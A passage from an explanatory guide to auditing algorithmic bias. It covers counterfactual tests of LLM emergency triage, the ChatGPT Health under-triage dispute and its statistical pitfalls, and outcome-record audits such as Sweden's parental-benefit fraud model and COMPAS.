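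An auditor who tests 20 details should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, so the result of 0.023 would not be significant. Opposite effects can cancel out across complaints, so the auditor can also test each complaint separately, but should choose the complaints before seeing the results.

### Ten open models and one added line

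Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, applied this approach to ten open models, which anyone can download and run. They used 352 real emergency department visits by children, chosen for their detailed records, and 245 cases in the style of the index's handbook. Each model rated each case first without changes and then with one added line about a detail such as the patient's race, insurance or way of arriving. The researchers tested 18 kinds of detail and instructed the models to ignore most of them.

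Before looking for bias, the researchers ran the cases five times. Seven models gave the same answers in every run. Another gave the same level in all five runs for only 3.7 percent of cases, so the researchers dropped it.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, had an any-shift rate of 16.02 percent. A version that the researchers had trained further on triage cases had a rate of 5.27 percent, the lowest of the nine remaining models. (The two models' rates for individual details on the 352 hospital cases average about 20 and 6 percent, so the overall figures may include the handbook cases or weight the details differently.) Larger models and medical models did not reliably have lower rates. GPT-OSS-120B and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT both had rates of about 41 percent.

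A model could get a low rate by ignoring the added line. To rule this out, the researchers added lines that should change the level. When the line stated that the child was having a seizure, the further-trained model moved every case to a more urgent level. Its steadiness on the handbook cases is less convincing, because its training data also included 245 handbook-style cases, which may have been the same ones used in the test.

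Aljohani and colleagues call every shift "counterfactual sensitivity" and use "potential bias" only for shifts without a medical justification. Race, language, insurance and housing should not change a child's level if the symptoms are the same, but a warning call from an ambulance crew, a recent hospital stay or concern about the child's safety at home might be a good reason to change it. The figures of 16.02 and 5.27 percent include both kinds of shift. When the added line mentioned concerns about safety at home, the original Qwen model moved 33 percent of cases to a more urgent level. A paediatrician might well approve of these shifts, but the instructions had told the model to ignore this detail, so the shifts also show that it failed to follow instructions.

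Even for race and language, the any-shift rate overstates bias because it includes the effect of adding any line at all to the original case. Adding the line "English" alone changed 19 percent of the Qwen model's levels. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing the results of two different added lines. The table uses the researchers' figures for the original Qwen model on the 352 hospital cases. The last column subtracts moves to a more urgent level from moves to a less urgent one.

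| Added line | Less urgent (%) | More urgent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | +2.0 |
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | +9.4 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | −8.2 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | +17.6 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | −13.1 |

Stating a child's race often changed the urgency rating, in 16 percent of cases for "White" and 19 percent for "Black", but the two labels moved ratings in almost the same direction overall. Language and housing made a much larger difference. The model rated children who needed an interpreter or lacked stable housing as more urgent than other children with the same symptoms.

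### Twenty teams and one added word

Some developers have several language models discuss a patient before they settle on a triage level, hoping that the group will correct its members' mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also removes bias. They built 20 teams, each with five copies of one model, by combining five models with four ways of sharing answers. In one, every copy saw all the others' answers, and in another, each saw only those of the copy before it in a chain. The copies first answered separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing others'. A final step used the revised answers to choose the team's level.

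The 120 cases came from real visits to the same Boston hospital. The researchers inserted one word, so that "A 47-year-old male" became "A 47-year-old Black male" or "A 47-year-old White male". Both versions had an extra word in the same place, so this comparison avoids the problem of the added line.

All 20 teams rated the Black version more urgent than the White version on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. This is equivalent to a net 2 to 7 patients in every 100 moving up one level of urgency. The researchers ran each team three times, and the Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs and equally urgent in the other three. The runs are not independent because the teams shared the same cases and only five models, but noise alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent direction. Most teams also rated Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than White ones, so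 the word "White" may have lowered urgency as much as "Black" raised it.

In one example, a man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Someone who read either record alone would have seen a reasonable level that all five copies agreed on.

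Several common checks missed the bias for this reason. The teams were about equally accurate for both versions, with average errors that differed by at most 0.044 levels on the 60 cases with a known hospital level. In a separate run with two of the models, the researchers collected 1,983 explanations from pairs in which the team gave the two versions different levels, and none mentioned race. Removing race from the information given to the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the members' earlier answers already reflected race.

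Checks on a team's individual models missed the race gap only when they looked at one version of a case at a time. When Wang and colleagues gave single models matched pairs, the gap was clear. Qwen3, for example, rated the Black version more urgent 80 times and the White version more urgent 25 times. The paper's broader warning, that a team can be biased even when its members pass their own audits, rests on a weaker result about sex. In one arrangement of Qwen3, a sex difference in who should get a scan appeared during the discussion, although the first answers had shown none. It involved only ten cases, all of which moved in men's favour, and it disappeared by the final decision.

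Testing models individually gives a poor estimate of the size of a team's bias. In the chain arrangement, Qwen3's gap grew from −0.033 in the separate answers to −0.064 in the final decision, while Mistral's shrank from −0.086 to −0.053. An auditor should therefore submit both versions of each test case to the complete system and compare its final answers.

### From a written case to a real patient

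Even a well-run test of this kind uses tidier cases than those a working emergency department enters. Young and Matthews list what their written cases leave out, including how ill the patient looks, how hard they are breathing, whether they can walk and what the ambulance crew reported. Aljohani and colleagues kept only visits with detailed records, but a busy nurse may type three words and skip the blood pressure. With less medical information, a model might rely more on age or sex, or give everyone level 3. Young and Matthews suggest that bias in real encounters is at least as large as in their test, but their data can't establish that.

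The mix of patients differs too. Young and Matthews chose similar numbers of cases from each level, so 16.8 percent of their patients were at level 1, compared with 5.9 percent in the hospital's records. The any-shift rate in their sample is therefore not the share of the hospital's patients whose level would change. An auditor who knows the hospital's mix can reweight the results to match it, but the reweighted rate would still describe tidy cases.

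An inserted word is also an unusual source of information about a patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real records reveal a patient's background through names, postcodes and the way staff write. A model whose output doesn't change when the word "Black" is added may still respond to those clues. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested indirect details in positive and negative wordings, and found that they often changed the triage level with either wording. To study such clues, an auditor can change names or postcodes instead of labels, though each change needs its own neutral comparison. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, swapping a name for another from the same sex and ethnic group changed 9.9 percent of DeepSeek's levels, with no clear direction.

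Matched pairs cannot detect bias in how staff describe patients before the software receives the case. If a nurse describes a man as "in severe pain" and a woman with the same symptoms as "anxious", the woman may wait longer even if the software would treat the same words identically for either patient. A matched pair misses this bias because it uses the same description for both patients. To find it, an auditor would need records of how staff describe comparable patients, or would need to observe triage as it happens.

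The model is only part of what a hospital buys. The product may also add instructions, look up guidelines, block some answers or require a certain format, which can change the result, as the dispute over ChatGPT Health shows. The supplier may have trained the model further, which cut the any-shift rate by two-thirds in Aljohani and colleagues' study. An auditor can test the open model to find out which details are worth checking in the product. The auditor then has to submit the same pairs to a copy of the product that has the hospital's settings and is kept apart from the real queue, to see how those details affect its results.

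## When the test produces the result: the dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Over three days that week, Ramaswamy and colleagues sent it 960 messages from invented patients and found that it under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues then gave the same cases to six other models (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). The models' under-triage rate ranged from 17 to 50 percent, depending on how the researchers worded the case and what kind of answer they asked for.

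### The audit

Ramaswamy and colleagues had query access to a closed product. Five team members used the public website and started a new conversation for each message. They could not choose the model, which their log recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini.

The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They sent each of the 60 cases 16 times to cover every combination of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care.

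Every message told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians set the reference standard from medical guidelines. They accepted one level for half the cases and two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline.

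When D was the only right answer, ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 responses. In borderline cases, 13.3 percent of answers differed from the baseline when family or friends offered reassurance, compared with 3.3 percent when they didn't. Most of these changes were towards less urgent care, a point stressed in the published abstract, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the reassurance, though not significantly. The reassurance seems to have made borderline answers less stable, but there is little evidence that it consistently made them less urgent.

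Race and sex had no significant effect. In the same clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 17.0 percent of responses for Black patients and 14.3 percent for the others. The confidence interval for the odds of under-triage ranges from half as high for Black patients as for the others to more than seven times as high, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a meaningful difference. They also stated race only for Black patients, so the comparison includes any effect of adding a word to the prompt.

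### Four cases behind the headline

Only four of the 60 cases had D as their single right answer, and all four involved either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

| Emergency case | Measurements included? | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Yes | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | No | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Yes | 5 of 16 |
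| Diabetic ketoacidosis | No | 0 of 16 |

Changing an asthma patient's race or insurance does not create a new asthma attack. If ChatGPT Health misjudges the attack once, it will probably misjudge most of the 16 versions. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such clustered responses are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per case, and ρ measures how similar the responses to the same case are, from 0 (no more similar than responses to different cases) to 1 (identical). The counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.6, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as 6 independent cases. The 95 percent confidence interval around 52 percent therefore runs from roughly 20 to 80 percent, rather than the roughly 40 to 63 percent that 64 independent cases would give. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because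 the calculation treats the two versions of each illness as unrelated.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) allowed for clustering in a similar test. The chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5 percent. Because those responses came from only 28 cases, the researchers reported an interval of 1.8 to 15.9 percent. Treating the responses as independent would have narrowed it to about 4 to 8 percent.

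A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its answers, according to the peer-review file published with the paper. After the reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses to these cases were correct. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 percent. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the product misses real emergencies.

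People who repeated the result often left out the small number of cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the team's own institution, mentioned the textbook emergencies but not that the headline result was based on four cases. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji wrote that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged over 50 percent of emergency cases, without mentioning the textbook emergencies or the number of cases.

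### The same cases in four formats

The reviewer also suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words. The team replied that they had not tested other prompts and that a fixed set of letters left less room for subjective interpretation. They also argued that real patients give less complete information, so the product would probably do no better in practice.

OpenAI objected to the format too. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a statement reported by Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

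Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They used the baseline version of each of the 60 cases, in which the patient is a man of unstated race, nobody plays down the symptoms and there are no barriers to care. They gave these cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For two of the formats, they had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or urgency.

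| Wording of the case | Answer | Right level, all 60 cases (%) | Under-triage, four emergency cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while emergency under-triage tripled. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed most of the format's effect on emergencies.

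### Turning prose into a letter

Most of the increase in under-triage came from how the models handled missing information in free-text answers. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, they typically wrote that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges to assign each answer a letter. They told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore advice that applied only under certain conditions. The scale has no level for "today", which falls between D and C, and the judges usually chose C, the less urgent of the two. When the researchers asked the models being tested for only a letter, they chose D for this patient all 12 times. Across the four emergencies, every free-text answer that a judge scored as under-triage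 got a C.

The choice of judge could matter as much as the choice of format. With the original wording and free-text answers, one judge gave a D to one of the six answers about this patient, and the other gave a D to five of them. Across all four emergency cases in this format, under-triage was 46 percent by the first judge and 25 percent by the second. The 35.4 percent in the table is the average of the two.

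About 60 percent of the patient-style free-text answers said more urgent care would be needed if certain details the model hadn't been given turned out to apply, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. These shares are approximate because the researchers counted the answers by keyword search. In a real conversation the patient could reply and the advice might change, but a test that stops after one message scores the provisional answer as final.

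The reference standard caused further disagreement. A physician reviewed 24 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to score, without seeing the judges' letters. In the 15 most disputed, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the answer recommended, but would have chosen a level within the range accepted by Ramaswamy and colleagues in only six. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency room. This is the opinion of one doctor, who co-authored the challenge, against that of three who had worked from guidelines. It doesn't show that the original standard was wrong, but it does mean that some of the measured error may be disagreement between doctors.

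### What the challenge leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available where they worked. Comparing their 17 percent with the original 52 percent is also misleading, because they ran only the baseline version of each case. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four baseline emergencies, or 25 percent. It was right on 80.0 percent of all 60 baseline cases, close to the other models' 81.8 percent with the same prompt.

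One result still counts against ChatGPT Health. In the asthma case with measurements, the patient had low blood oxygen and was breathing out at little more than 60 percent of his usual best. All six models sent him to the emergency room in both runs with the original prompt, but ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of its 16 responses. The prompt alone can't explain this difference. ChatGPT Health may have judged the case less accurately, or being made to choose a letter may have affected it more than it affected the other models.

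Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first study suggests that the second explanation is possible. For a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Both Claude models recommended it in every run of both formats. Nobody can tell which explanation is right for ChatGPT Health without testing its free-text answers.

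That first study had the opposite result from the second. On 17 cases that language models had written under a physician's direction, accuracy was 70.1 percent with patient-style messages and free answers and 63.6 percent with the exam-style prompt. But the study had changed the background instructions along with the format, and one set of patient messages left out measurements. An earlier version of the paper, which reported only this study, attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability". After the second study, the researchers softened the title and withdrew their general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures.

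The researchers also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. But elsewhere in the paper they write that "identical advice" scored differently. Their own figures also depend on the same four emergencies. With the original prompt, all eight under-triaged responses came from the asthma case without measurements.

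The challenge doesn't affect everything in the original audit. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. In one case, it appeared all 16 times when the message had no laboratory results and never when the message included normal ones. Auditors could see whether the banner was there without interpreting prose, and they could not have found this problem by testing the underlying model without the product.

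### Retests on other systems

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, sent the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical sources. The team included two of the original auditors. OpenEvidence under-triaged in 12.5 percent of its responses to emergency cases, and reassurance from family or friends had no detectable effect. Because the prompts were the same, the test's wording can't explain the large gap between OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health, although this comparison also rests on four emergency cases.

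Retests on smaller open models found that the same format can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 cases with patient-style wording. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points in the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and lowered it by 10 points in the larger. From the models' internal activity as they read each case, the researchers could tell emergencies from other cases about equally well in both formats, which suggests that the format mainly affected how the models chose an answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) limited four small models to two or three sentences of reasoning. One gained 15.4 points of accuracy and another lost 20.5.

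OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the rates may no longer apply. An auditor should expect format to affect newer models' answers too, but can't predict in which direction.

### Checks to make before reporting a rate

An auditor can test two wordings of each case with two answer formats and report the under-triage rate for all four combinations. If the rate runs from 17 to 50 percent, an average would hide the most important finding, that the result depends on the wording and format. The format closest to real use deserves the most weight. That is a fixed triage level for a hospital tool that always returns one, and free text for a chatbot, ideally with patient replies written in advance so that the model can ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with such replies the most important missing experiment, including in their own work.

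Scoring needs a separate test, because new answers can differ in content as well as format. The auditor can have two judges score the same free-text answers twice, once by the main recommendation alone and once by what the patient should do if the stated condition applies. People should then score a sample. When Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with 240 recommendations, their language-model judge agreed with the human coders 81.6 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 82.6 percent of the time. The auditor can count answers that fit no level separately, as Jia and colleagues did with OpenEvidence's 65 refusals.

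Adding cases usually helps more than adding versions of the same case. With 960 messages, an auditor could test 120 different cases in four formats, twice each. That would leave no messages for testing 16 versions of every patient, so the auditor has to choose at the start between measuring how often a product misses emergencies and testing whether details such as race change its answers.

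## Auditing from records of who was selected

An auditor who can't submit test cases may still be able to obtain outcome records. These show decisions about real people, so the auditor needn't worry about whether an invented case is realistic. But the records cover only the people someone chose to investigate.

### Errors that nobody looked for

The hypothetical welfare office receives 1,000 claims a week and checks the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose half the claims come from women, and one in five claims contains an error, for women and men alike.

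| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked | 70 | 30 |
| Errors found | 35 | 15 |
| Errors in unchecked claims | 65 | 85 |

Women and men make 100 errors each, but staff found 35 of the women's errors and 15 of the men's because the software sent staff to more of the women's claims. The office knows only the first three rows, so an official could easily conclude that women make most of the mistakes.

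An auditor can use these records to calculate how often a check finds an error, which is 50 percent for both sexes. But nobody knows how many correct claims there are, so the auditor can't calculate how likely the office is to check someone whose claim is correct, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

A random sample solves this problem. Suppose the office also draws 100 claims at random, 50 from each sex, and finds 10 errors in each half. That suggests an error rate of 20 percent, so about 400 women and 400 men submitted correct claims. The software therefore sent staff to 35 of those 400 women (8.8 percent) and 15 of those 400 men (3.8 percent). The method works because a claim's chance of being in the sample does not depend on its score. But staff must check these claims as thoroughly as the others, and the sample has to be large, because with 10 errors in 50 claims, the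 true rate could be from about 11 to 33 percent.

Agencies have a reason to keep random samples small, since most random checks find nothing. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency went from 93,150 random checks on a parental benefit in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017, as it moved to checking people whom its software had picked, according to its report on wrong payments, *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018).

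### The Swedish parental-benefit model

The benefit pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. The agency's model scored applicants and automatically sent those with the highest scores to investigators who look for intentional fraud. Starting in October 2021, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking how the model worked. The agency refused nearly every request and once withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

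The journalists got their data from ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded in a 2018 report that the model did not treat applicants equally. When the journalists asked for the data behind that report, ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to hand over. Auditors can therefore ask every body that has inspected a system, as well as the one that runs it. An agency's own tests may also be useful. In the UK, the Public Law Project used an information request to get the benefits department's internal assessment of a fraud model, which had found significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

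The Swedish data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random, and the model had picked the other 5,082. For each person, the records showed whether investigators had found a mistake, but not the model's score or inputs. The records came in five versions, each with a single characteristic such as sex or income. The journalists could not link the versions, so they couldn't tell whether women of foreign background fared worse than other women.

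Lighthouse Reports tested the records against six definitions of fairness:

- **Demographic parity** compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the model picked.
- **False positive balance** compares the share of people without mistakes whom the model picked.
- **False negative balance** compares the share of people with mistakes whom the model did not pick.
- **Predictive parity** compares precision, the share of the people picked who turned out to have made a mistake.
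- **Equal burden** compares a group's share of the people picked with its share of the people with mistakes in the random sample.
- **ISF's version** of equal burden uses the group's share of the mistakes that the model found, instead of its share of the people picked.

The table gives the ratio between groups for three of these. A ratio of 2 means the figure for the group named first was twice the figure for the other group.

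| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

By both burden measures, all four groups named first were over-represented compared with the mistakes they made. The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people of Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. But it picked only about half a percent of applicants, so it missed nearly all the mistakes in every group. The differences in false negative rates must therefore be small in absolute terms.

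The ratio for women shows what lies behind these figures. About 977,730 people applied in 2017. Men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that 429,614 applicants were men, which leaves 548,116 women. With a ratio of 1.5, the model's 5,082 picks would consist of about 3,340 women and 1,740 men:

selection rate for women = 3,340/548,116 ≈ 0.61 percent

selection rate for men = 1,740/429,614 ≈ 0.41 percent

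Without the random sample, an auditor would know that about two-thirds of the people picked were women, but not whether the same was true of applicants.

The random sample also showed no higher rate of mistakes among women than among men. With about 590 women and 460 men, it was too small to rule out a gap of up to about six percentage points. But investigators found mistakes in about a third of the random cases, so even a six-point gap would mean that women made mistakes only about 1.2 times as often as men. That isn't enough to explain why the model picked women 1.5 times as often.

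### Why the measures disagree

The model was more precise for people of foreign background, yet it wrongly flagged them more often. Both can be true because precision divides by the number of people flagged, while the false positive rate divides by the number of people who made no mistake.

Suppose 10,000 people of foreign background and 10,000 of Swedish background apply. The model flags 100 people of foreign background, 72 of them correctly, and 40 of Swedish background, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is then 72 percent for the foreign-background group and 60 percent for the Swedish-background group, a ratio of 1.2, as in the real data. But it has wrongly flagged 28 people of foreign background and only 16 of Swedish background.

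In general, if m is a group's rate of mistakes,

false positive rate = selection rate × (1 − precision)/(1 − m)

An auditor can use this formula to check whether the published ratios are consistent. Arnek and Lovén report that staff found errors for 64 percent of the people the model picked in 2017. If precision was 60 percent for women and 65 percent for men, and both groups made errors equally often, the ratio of false positive rates should be 1.5 × 0.40/0.35, or 1.71, which matches the published figure.

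For foreign background, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 0.28/0.40, or 1.75, if both groups made mistakes equally often. The published figure is 2.4. Mistake rates of about 49 percent for people of foreign background and 30 percent for others would explain the difference. If precision was close to the agency's figure, investigators must also have found mistakes more often among people of foreign background in the random sample. Some of the gap in selection rates would then reflect a real difference in recorded mistakes, although people of foreign background were 2.5 times as likely to be picked with a mistake rate only 1.6 times as high. The finding about women is stronger evidence of unfairness because differences in mistakes don't explain it.

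This kind of disagreement became well known in 2016 through COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over the next two years. The software was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. But it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and more often labelled white defendants as low-risk when they went on to reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this measure and argued that a high score was fair because it meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

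Alexandra Chouldechova, who later reviewed the Swedish analysis, showed in 2017 why both sides could be right about the numbers. For any group,

false positive rate = m/(1 − m) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

where m is now the share of the group who reoffend. Suppose that a system has a precision of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent for two groups. If half of one group reoffend, its false positive rate is 33 percent. If a fifth of the other group reoffend, its false positive rate is only 8 percent. Unless a system makes no errors, it can't equalise all three measures for groups that reoffend at different rates.

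Someone defending the Swedish model could use this argument for foreign background, education or income, if mistake rates differed between those groups. The argument doesn't work for sex, because women and men made mistakes at about the same rate. It was therefore not mathematically necessary for the model to pick women more often, wrongly flag them more often and be less precise about them.

### The agency's own fairness test

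The Swedish agency rejected ISF's findings and later designed its own procedure to ensure equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of it and applied the procedure to the 2017 data.

1. For each group, the agency compares the group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model picked. The model fails if the share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency does no further tests for that group.
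2. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of the people picked with its share of the people picked who had made mistakes. A difference of more than 10 points is a failure.
3. If the model fails again, the agency's legal department decides whether to use it anyway.

Only higher education failed step 1, because graduates' share had halved, but it passed step 2. The agency could therefore have kept using the model without changing anything.

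The limits in step 1 are very loose. Men were 43.94 percent of the random sample, so their share of the people the model picked could fall to 22 percent before it counted as halved. At that point, a woman would be 2.8 times as likely as a man to face an investigation. The actual ratio of 1.5 is well below that. Similarly, any group that makes up more than a sixth of applicants can be 2.5 times as likely as everyone else to be picked without doubling its share.

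Step 2 would miss large differences in precision. With about two-thirds of the picks women, the model could pass even if 65 percent of its picks were correct among men and only 43 percent among women. The test is even weaker for small groups. If a minority makes up 8 percent of the people picked, its share can't fall by more than 8 points, so the model would pass even if everyone picked from that minority had done nothing wrong.

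An auditor who receives an operator's fairness results should therefore also ask for the test procedure and the limits for passing. The auditor can test both by working out the most unequal result that would still pass.

### "A human decides"

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that wrongly picking some groups more often doesn't disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them.

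This defence doesn't account for the harm an investigation itself can do. The agency delays payments while it investigates, and some parents told the journalists that they had been left without money for essentials. Even if a careful investigator clears someone of wrongdoing, their payments have still been delayed. The agency also didn't explain why it had designed an equal-treatment procedure if being investigated was no disadvantage, saying only that this was "appropriate".

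The agency also argued that its models find more mistakes than random selection. Its figures support this, with errors for 64 percent of the people the model picked and in 34 percent of random checks. The comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because staff sometimes checked several applications from a person the model had picked, which gave them more chances to find an error. In any case, a model can find more errors than random selection and still treat women unfairly.

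In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. Its letter announcing the inspection, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been legal. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to check the model against the EU AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back because it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The audit helped start the inspection, but the timing doesn't prove that either of them made the agency stop.

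Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, found that the agency and six others had limited knowledge of the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions, partly because they weren't sure how to investigate it without breaking rules on personal data. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reported in November that IMY would also inspect the employment service's AI system for deciding what help unemployed people get.

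### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A random sample shows how often investigators record an error, which depends on what they count as one. In 2014 the Swedish agency's random checks found errors in about 10 percent of applications. In 2015 the figure was 35 percent, partly because staff had started to record smaller errors. When the agency reviewed 1,013 random cases from 2017 more closely, it found that 269 would have led to a wrong payment, and in 40 of those the error was only a few minutes. Arnek and Lovén add that the checks probably missed some errors.

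A mistake isn't necessarily fraud either. To estimate fraud, the agency assumed a mistake was intentional if an application had at least two wrongly claimed days, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. By that rule, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that with a threshold of four days, the share would be just over 6 percent. An auditor can use these records to measure how well the model found mistakes, but not how well it found fraud.

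The best-known example of a wrong target comes from US health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that picks patients for a programme offering extra help with complex illnesses. The software scored patients by the predicted cost of their care over the next year, and those above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

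The researchers had the scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for qualifying automatically, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions. The software looked fair when the researchers compared scores with later costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked them as less in need of help. Removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

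Query access alone would not have revealed this. The software didn't use race, so two invented patients who differed only in race would have received the same score. An auditor could have found that changing a patient's past costs changed the score, but the developer intended that. The bias arose because less was spent on real Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, and only records of both illness and spending could show it. Outcome records would not have shown it if they had covered only the outcome that the software predicted. An auditor should therefore ask for a measure of need that is independent of the system's target.

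Records can also mislead when staff change the outcome they are trying to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a child-welfare dataset in which staff decided which reports about children to investigate. About 25 percent of the children were reported again within six months. The estimated rate was 30 percent if staff investigated nobody and 20 percent if they investigated everybody. If a model correctly rates a child as high-risk and an investigation then protects the child, the rating will look like a false alarm in the records. The Swedish data don't have this problem, because parents made their mistakes before anyone checked.

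### Comparing success rates

When there is no random sample, auditors often compare the success rate of checks in each group. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, now known as the outcome test. The reasoning is that if checks on women find errors less often than checks on men, the office must be checking women on weaker grounds. The test needs only the records of people who were selected, so it avoids the selective labels problem.

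It can find bias where there is none and miss real bias. For example, two offices might know each claimant's exact risk of an error and check everyone above a cut-off.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Men's risks | Half 90%, half 10% | Half 60%, half 40% |
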